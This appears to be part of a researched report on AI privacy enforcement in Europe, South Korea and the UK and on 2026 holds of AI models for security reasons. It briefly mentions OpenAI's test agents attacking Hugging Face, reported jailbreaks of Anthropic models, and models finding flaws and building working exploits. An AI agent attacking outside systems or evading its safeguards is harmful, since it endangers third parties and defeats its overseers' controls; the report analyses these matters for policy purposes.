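| Jensen Huang | Their own judgement | No new legal penalty |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Customers' choices and existing liability | Lost sales and lawsuits |
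| Satya Nadella | Independent testing, monitoring and customers' control of their data | Bad test results, and penalties if a law or contract provides them |
| Karpf | Government rules and active enforcement | Fines and liability |

These differences matter most for privacy. The argument that rules on use work better than delay is persuasive only if somebody makes and enforces the rules. Karpf and a data protection authority can both make that argument. Huang cannot easily make it while opposing new laws, unless the existing laws are good enough, and those laws still leave gaps in the protection of chat logs and inferred traits.

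## What happened when privacy regulators stopped AI services or made them change?

When privacy regulators stopped an AI service or one of its uses of data, companies usually added privacy notices, ways to opt out and other safeguards within weeks or months. The stops had little effect on models that companies had already trained. Regulators have also supervised launches, where a company shows them its plans and takes their advice without halting anything. Supervision has covered many more products than stops have, but most of the evidence that it works comes from the regulators themselves, and companies may cooperate mainly because they fear a stop.

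In Europe, a company needs a legal ground under the GDPR for every use of personal data. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned, who can object. Sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, normally requires explicit consent. AI developers can hardly ask everyone whose words appear on the web, so they tend to rely on legitimate interests and offer an opt-out.

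| Case | What stopped | Main legal objection | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Use of data about people in Italy | No legal ground for training, too little information, no age check | About four weeks in 2023 |
| Meta, European Union | Training on adults' public posts | Doubts about relying on legitimate interests | June 2024 to May 2025 |
| Grok, European Union | Training on some public posts on X | Training began before users could opt out | Permanently, from August 2024 |
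| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads of the app | Data sent abroad without consent | 15 February to 28 April 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Use of data about people in Italy | Too little information about how the company used data | Since January 2025; still in force in March 2026 |

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT allowed some users to see the titles of other people's chats. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using personal data about people in Italy. The fault prompted the order, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting so much personal data to train its models, had not told people about the collection, and did not check users' ages. The order did not mention closing the service, but a chatbot can't answer without processing what people type, so OpenAI shut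 ChatGPT to people in Italy on 1 April.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and listed the changes it wanted in return. ChatGPT reopened on 28 April. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary that is otherwise scathing about European enforcement, reports that by then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check. It argues that OpenAI acted because a regulator forced it to. The timing supports this, since OpenAI made the changes within four weeks of the order but not in the four months before it.

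The models stayed the same. ChatGPT came back with the training that the Garante had objected to, and an opt-out affects only future training. The age check relied on what users entered, so a child could pass it by lying.

The Garante investigated for another year and a half. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. It concluded that OpenAI had begun training without identifying a legal ground, told people too little, failed to report the March 2023 fault to the regulator and had no system for verifying ages. It also accused OpenAI of not running an earlier campaign it had ordered for May 2023.

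OpenAI challenged the decision, and a court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court based its ruling on which country's regulator could punish the company (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). A company that operates across the European Union answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main office. When the Garante opened its formal case on 26 January 2024, no authority had yet recognised OpenAI as having such an office. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one twenty days later.

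The judge ruled that the Garante had started the case lawfully but then had to hand it to Ireland's regulator. The Garante argued that it could keep the case because the violations were over. The judge rejected this argument because regulators would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before they knew which of them had the authority to decide.

The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. The 2023 ban was not at issue, and according to the judgment, any national authority may still take provisional measures when people need urgent protection. National authorities can thus stop a service at short notice, but they may be unable to punish the violations they find if the company opens an office in another country before they finish the case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a structural weakness that scholars, regulators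 and privacy advocates have documented for years.

The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that the fine was the only final penalty any European authority had imposed over the launch of generative AI. Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision on its launch. The Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

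### How the Italian stop affected programmers

Stopping an AI service also has drawbacks for the people who use it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers' work by comparing programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT stayed available. The study used public records for more than 36,000 people from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to check whether each person did any productive work on each day from Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban and the week after. If the Italians' work changed and the others' did not, the ban is the likely cause.

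| Programmers | Average chance of recording work on a given day | Estimated effect of the ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Less experienced (account opened in 2017 or later) | 23.4% | +1.9 (weak evidence) |
| Experienced (account opened before 2017) | 22.9% | −0.8 (not significant) |

Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely than usual to record work on the first two working days of the ban. The effect then shrank, and it could plausibly be chance. Firmer evidence suggests that the quality of their work improved, as project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems, though the evidence for this is weak.

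Beginners may have been more productive without ChatGPT because they no longer spent so long repairing its code, which was often faulty in 2023, or because it no longer distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not tell which explanation was right.

The first version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), gave a much more alarming figure. It reported that output in Italy fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered. It covered about 8,000 people, and the drop appeared only in releases (the finished versions of software that programmers publish) and only among people who listed an employer or other organisation. Releases are rare, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points halved them. Other measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 version replaces this one, so the 50% figure is out of date as an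 estimate of the ban's effect.

Both versions found that people looked for ways around the block. Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's relative scale on the first working day of the ban, and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by roughly 9%. Searches show interest rather than use, and people also use Tor for other things. But the ban did not protect the data of anyone who got around the block and kept using ChatGPT.

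The study covers four working days in 2023, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Programmers depend on AI far more now, so a similar stop would probably disrupt their work more.

### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

The stop in South Korea was narrower. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot app there in January 2025. After the country's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, raised concerns about how the app handled data, DeepSeek withdrew it from Korean app stores on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

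In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included text that users had typed, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek stopped sending the text there on 10 April. It also published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their chats out of training. Downloads resumed on 28 April after being suspended for about ten weeks. The suspension could not undo the transfer, but the commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred text deleted.

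DeepSeek, by contrast, claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. At the end of January 2025, the Garante banned it from using data about people in Italy. The Cross-Border Data Forum said the ban was still in force in March 2026 and attributed it to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek's app within three weeks of each other, which makes them a better comparison than most. South Korea's suspension led to changes because DeepSeek accepted the regulator's authority and wanted its app back in the stores. Italy's ban has mostly kept the app out of the country, which may protect Italians but doesn't improve the product.

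Neither stop affected the open-weight models DeepSeek had released. This matters less for privacy than for security, because a model running on someone's own computer does not need to send anything to DeepSeek.

### Training on Europeans' posts

Meta planned to start training its language models in June 2024 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. Its main regulator in the European Union is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. Meta agreed to pause that month after talks with the DPC. *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says that one provider "voluntarily paused" such plans after the DPC intervened, where "voluntarily" means only that the DPC didn't have to issue an order.

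The DPC used the time to ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, when a company may train AI on personal data. In December 2024 the board answered that legitimate interests could be a valid legal ground, but that companies and regulators would have to judge each case. Meta then gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, removed some identifying details from the data and filtered the models' outputs. It began training in May 2025, nearly a year later than planned.

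The Cross-Border Data Forum says the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal. But Meta did not have to ask for users' consent, so those who wanted to keep their posts out of the training data still had to object. The pause did not hold back Meta's models either. Llama 3.3, which Zaman and Garimella used to infer people's traits from their chats, came out halfway through it.

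The DPC was tougher with X (formerly Twitter). In May 2024, X began using public posts to train its chatbot Grok before it offered users a way to object. In August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X suspended the training, and the case ended in September when the company promised to make the suspension permanent.

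The promise was permanent but covered only posts that X had used between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The court case had not settled what X could do with other posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training on Europeans' public posts.

### Ireland's supervision of 180 products

Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) work on AI does not involve stopping services. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement, separate from formal inquiries, that the DPC calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A company tells the DPC about a product before it starts using people's data and hands over its briefings and risk assessments. DPC staff look for problems and recommend changes, ideally while the company can still alter the design.

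From 2021 to 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, ranging from language models and agents to face recognition and age checks. The companies it names include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference in May that AI now accounts for a quarter of the DPC's dealings with companies, and that 79% of those AI dealings concern generative AI (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

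Regulators can protect data better by acting before a developer trains a model on it, because nobody can reliably remove the data afterward. A recommendation at that stage can keep the data out. It also avoids interrupting a service that people already use, so they have no reason to look for a VPN.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) counts 97 recommendations to companies including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The DPC claims "significant improvements" in companies' legal grounds for using data, how much of it they use, what they tell people and how they protect children. But a count of products or recommendations measures the regulator's work rather than how well people are protected. To judge that, an outsider would need to see which recommendations each company followed and what happened to people's data afterwards.

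The DPC also has reasons to present its work favourably. It gave the figure of 97 in an application for an award. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report* (2025) describes the regulator's role as both promoting responsible use of personal data and fostering innovation. A regulator with both aims may be pleased when a product launches with a few changes, even if a privacy campaigner would have wanted it withdrawn.

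Transparency problems came up in 72% of the supervision decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). This may mean that the DPC checks carefully. It may also mean that large companies, after five years of advice, still neglect the basic duty to tell people how their data is used. Some companies gave reasons for not telling people, for instance that criminals could evade a fraud detector if they knew how it worked. The DPC replied that telling people afterwards does not excuse a company from telling them beforehand.

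### The UK and Meta's Muse agent

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also sought changes without stopping any AI services. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). They are to explain more clearly how they train models on personal information and make it easier for people to exercise their rights. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the ICO accepts it is still unclear how people can have their details removed from a trained model, a problem the Italian order also left unsolved in 2023.

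Meta launched Muse, an agent that can read its users' email and act for them, in the UK in November. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the regulator talked to Meta beforehand about its legal duties, and that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting so that the ICO can examine the technology, users' experience and their feedback as the product develops. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) adds that Meta had revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the competition regulator, which did not disclose the altered clauses.

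Continued monitoring suits an agent better than a single check before launch, because many faults appear only once people connect real accounts, and Meta will keep changing the product. The scheme is too new to have results. The ICO's announcement of the scheme gives no end date and no penalty for leaving it, although Meta must obey data protection law whether or not it stays.

The scheme may also miss the people most exposed. Users can report that Muse sent the wrong email or shared too much, but the people who write to them usually don't know that Muse reads their messages, so they can't complain. A supervised launch lets this exposure begin while the regulator is still learning about the product.

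### The promise not to train on private messages

Several companies had planned to train AI models on private messages that their agents or similar tools took from people's email and messaging accounts. Ireland's DPC told them this would violate the GDPR, and on 4 December 2026 it announced that they had committed not to do it.

The announcement does not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* notes, so people cannot find out whether their email provider is one of them. The commitments also cover only training, not what agents may read or what providers may keep.

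Training on sensitive data is less settled. Several companies have committed to the Data Protection Commission not to do it, but talks continue. In the meantime, the Commission reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, which doesn't help those who don't know that a company holds their messages.

Belgium's Autorité de protection des données (APD) made a similar distinction in a binding order about an app for creating personalised chatbots, announced on 17 November 2026 in *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD*. The authority accepted that the company could train its model on users' ordinary chats, because users could reasonably expect this and the company had safeguards in place. But it found that the company had no valid ground for training on sensitive details in those chats, because users had not given explicit consent.

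The Belgian regulator let the app keep operating and gave the company four months to comply. After that, it will charge €1,000 a day for each of two failings that remains unfixed. The company had already rewritten part of its privacy policy during the case. A full year of delay would cost €730,000, which could ruin a small developer but would hardly affect one of the largest, so this method works only if the penalty is proportionate to the company's size.

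### Do companies cooperate because they fear a stop?

Regulators do not choose at random between supervising an AI service and stopping it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in Italy, and X had begun training on people's posts, before the regulators intervened. Companies that show the DPC their plans in advance are probably more willing to change them. So supervision appears to work more smoothly than stops partly because the companies are different.

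The regulators' actions mostly produced notices, opt-outs and promises. These are useful, but none of the regulators has shown that a particular stop or supervised launch led to fewer leaks or fewer people being profiled. None of the stops slowed AI development in general, because each applied to one use of data or one service in one region.

The threat of a stop may still explain much of the cooperation. A company might have to spend €10 million to change a product, but lose €100 million if a regulator stopped it. If the company expects a 20% chance of a stop when it refuses, refusing costs it €20 million on average, so it makes the change. If the chance is only 5%, refusing costs €5 million on average, so it doesn't. When the threat is strong enough, the regulator never has to carry it out, and its record shows only friendly cooperation.

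The order of events in Ireland fits this explanation. The DPC took X to court two years before it obtained the commitments on private messages, and it still warns that it will take further action where necessary. But companies may also cooperate to avoid bad publicity, or to know that a product is legal before they spend money on it. Meta agreed to its pause two months before the DPC went to court against X, though it had already seen what happened to ChatGPT in Italy. These cases don't show which of these motives led the companies to cooperate.

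If the threat does matter, the Rome judgment may have weakened it, because a company with an Irish office now has less reason to fear a fine from any other EU authority. Much then depends on how forcefully the DPC is willing to act against companies it also advises.

Some promises are also easier to enforce than others. X made its promise in a court case, so breaking it would bring the company back before a judge. Meta's scheme for Muse is voluntary, so the ICO could penalise Meta only after showing that it had broken the law, not just the scheme. The DPC can check the December commitments by demanding to see what the companies train on, but customers and journalists can't hold the companies to those commitments without knowing which companies made them.

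## What happened when AI models were held back for security?

In 2026, developers and the US government held back AI models for security reasons at least four times. Some of these holds gave selected defenders a head start, and others gave developers time to add safeguards. During the longest hold, defenders found thousands of software flaws, but by November only about one in eight of those reported were publicly recorded as fixed. Nobody has shown that any of the holds prevented an attack, though a prevented attack would leave little evidence.

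| What was held back | Who decided | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws | From 7 April, with no end date |
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Reported ways around the models' safeguards | 12 June to 1 July |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security concerns, with few public details | 26 June to 9 July |
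| Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Use of each new Anthropic model in capabilities research | Anthropic | An experiment in pacing | 14 days per model |
| General release of new frontier models from Anthropic | Anthropic | Filters against misuse need to improve | Until they do |

(Anthropic announced the last three together in November.)

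### Mythos and the defenders

On 7 April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had in a few weeks found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had already fixed both flaws, so outsiders could confirm they were real. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about a flaw but lets people check later that the company has not changed its description.

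Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, received the model for defensive work, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted to release models of this strength widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic had added about 150 organisations in areas such as power, water and healthcare. In October the company moved the partners into a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

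Outsiders can follow only the flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of them, which showed these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
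| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

The stages don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. In May the figure was 6%, or 97 of 1,596, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share fixed doubled in just over five months, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

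### Why VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, used Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the status of each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries. Anthropic had withdrawn 419 and marked 1,654 as duplicates, leaving 5,276. Of those, 217 were marked "fixed", 4,866 were with maintainers, and Anthropic had not yet reported 193.

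The German site KIberblick explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that the 629 count includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 count includes only entries whose status in the ledger is "fixed". The higher figure is probably closer to the number of repairs. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed privately in their own products, which may be the larger part of the project's benefit. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its critique with an advertisement for its own products.

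Garrity's criticism of the trend is harder to dismiss. Garrity had warned that the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely somebody else is to find it. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger and only 15 fixes, while the number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. If other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers may be too.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time between reporting a flaw and publishing its details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because others are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to act sooner, but many of them are volunteers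 with a long backlog of reports.

Some of those reports waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were awaiting assessment. The dashboard lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as real, a much higher share than in Stenberg's reports. But that rate covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms had examined, and it counts a flaw as real even if it had already been reported or the maintainer saw no need to fix it. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks the people to check everything. The service lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which moves much of the checking to them.

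There is little sign that attackers have benefited from the flaws. Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or about 0.5%. The flaws may have been less dangerous than Anthropic implied, or defenders may have reached them first, but the figures don't show which. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The ledger has since provided some of those details.

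### The export order against Anthropic

The second hold came from the government, and it cut off far more users than the order covered. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the company now needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disputed the order but withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

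The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials were worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak that works on a model with Mythos's hacking skills would justify concern, but outsiders could not judge how serious these were. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other government departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

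Officials and the company spent the next two weeks working together. Lutnick said the purpose was to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). The department first let Anthropic supply certain trusted partners, then lifted the controls completely on 30 June. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

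The 19-day hold may have led to better safeguards, but the public can't compare the models from before and after it. The drawbacks are easier to see. Defenders lost access to the models along with everyone else, at least until the exemption for trusted partners. Foreign developers kept working, and four days into the hold the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used to investigate its break-in.

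### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a milder restriction. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration was still working out how to test the security of new models.

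The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. Fortune (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's case and mentions the president's June order, under which companies can give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products overnight, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

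It is hard to say what anyone did during the delay. OpenAI says it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening its protections, but that work came before the preview (statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*). Officials cleared the model on 7 July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and OpenAI released it to the public two days later (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Neither OpenAI nor the officials published test results that would explain why the model was too risky for general release in June but not in July.

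On the day of the public release, OpenAI's test agents began the attack on Hugging Face, which also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the new model. For two weeks, the government had controlled which customers could use GPT-5.6, but the arrangement did not cover OpenAI's own tests.

### Anthropic's delays in November

The November measures restrict development as well as release. Anthropic delayed the start of its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters catch misuse more reliably.

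Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay to training, so the evidence for it is his general argument that AI abilities are advancing faster than safeguards. The release pause has a longer history. In June, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos's abilities and that, as far as it knew, so did every other developer. Reported jailbreaks led to the Commerce Department's order ten days later. Almost six months on, release again depends on better filters, and Anthropic itself will decide when they are good enough.

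It is too early to know what the six-week delay will achieve. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports repairs made before most of the delay, and the number means little without knowing how serious the problems were and how many remain. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. They might be able to tell whether the staff spent the time on security and alignment.

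Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect can be this small because staff can keep improving their methods in small experiments during the delay, so the January run will probably start from a better design than a November run would have.

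The 14-day wait may have more effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic keeps the wait in place as AI takes over more of AI research, it will delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants required by law, the group estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development.

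The six-week delay puts off dangerous AI by only two or three days, but it gives Anthropic's security staff the full six weeks to secure its computers before it trains a model worth stealing. Amodei says the delay is for security and alignment, so the time it gives the security staff is the fairer measure, but this also means that the delay is barely a slowdown. Lifland would go much further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China.

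### How much protected time can a hold give?

When a developer gives a model to defenders and withholds it from everyone else, the defenders have some protected time, in which they can use abilities that attackers lack. That time ends when the developer releases the model or when attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, whichever comes first. As a formula:

protected time = the smaller of H and L

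H is the length of the hold, and L is the lag before attackers have an equivalent model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured such a lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If attackers have to wait for open-weight models, L is about 183 to 213 days. Even a developer that never released its model would protect defenders for only that long, because attackers would then have a comparable open-weight model. A six-week hold would give defenders 42 days, or 20–23% of that time.

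By other estimates, open-weight models are less far behind the frontier, so six weeks is a larger share of the lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates a lag of 93 days for AI abilities in general.

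| Estimate | Most protected time possible (days) | Share that a six-week hold uses |
|---|---|---|
| Barry (hacking ability) | 183–213 | 20–23% |
| AISI (hacking ability) | 122–213 | 20–34% |
| Raschka (general ability) | 93 | 45% |

The calculation makes four assumptions:

1. Defenders get the model on the day it would otherwise have gone on sale.
2. No other company sells an equally capable model during the hold.
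3. Nobody steals the model, and no partner misuses it.
4. Open-weight developers catch up at the same rate whether or not the model is on sale.

The second is the most doubtful. If a competitor began selling a similar model after two months, attackers could try to get around that model's safeguards, and defenders might have only two months. The fourth could be wrong in the defenders' favour, because open-weight developers can't train on the outputs of a model that is off the market.

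The lag also differed by skill. Baptista and Chen report that in August GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. So defenders had lost their lead in finding flaws less than five months after Project Glasswing began, but attackers who relied on open-weight models still couldn't exploit flaws as well as Mythos could.

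The claim in the title of Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) was premature when he made it in June. A US government test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the best open-weight model of the time was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, which Mythos Preview clearly outperformed. By the end of August, Uren's claim was about half right.

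Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. Anyone could then download the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). By the formula, the partners had 14 days of protected time, which Z.ai cannot extend.

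Defenders also have to finish the repairs before the protected time runs out. Suppose they find a flaw on the first day, take 30 days to check and report it, wait 90 days for the maintainer's fix, and need another 30 days to get the fix onto people's computers. The total of 150 days fits within Epoch AI's six to seven months, but a six-week hold would end before the maintainer was halfway through. If maintainers met Anthropic's new 30-day deadline, the process would take 90 days, still more than twice as long as the hold.

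The last of those stages has become riskier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws being fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Holding back the strongest model doesn't stop such attacks, because attackers can use a model they already have.

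This arithmetic doesn't apply to Anthropic's six-week training delay, which gives defenders no protected time because they can't use a model that hasn't been trained. If open-weight developers kept working at their usual speed, the delay might shorten Anthropic's lead over them by up to six weeks.

### Promises to pause at a danger threshold

Companies have also promised in advance to stop if their models become too dangerous. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards it would need. If a model crosses the threshold before those safeguards are ready, the developer stops training or releasing it until they are. This approach is attractive because nobody has to agree today on how dangerous AI will become, and a company whose models stay below the threshold doesn't have to stop.

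Anthropic published the first well-known promise of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. OpenAI followed in December with similar limits on developing and releasing models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

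Companies have since loosened these promises, mostly because of competition. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would have to say so publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did. It would now consider a delay if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic sees little use in pausing alone. Its explanation, included in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay, is that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

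That is a fair point about a company whose rivals really would carry on, but the exception applies when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A developer in second place would never have to stop. If two developers each believed the other was ahead, neither would stop, even if both thought catastrophe was likely.

Amodei's November essay contains a newer and much shorter promise. He believes AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise has no exception for competitors, but it also has no threshold, test or outside judge. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

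In 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it had seen the model do, and it delayed training without a specific trigger. It did not present either hold as the result of a model crossing a pause threshold. Acting at its own discretion let the company move before any formal limit required it to, but a company with that discretion can also decide not to act.

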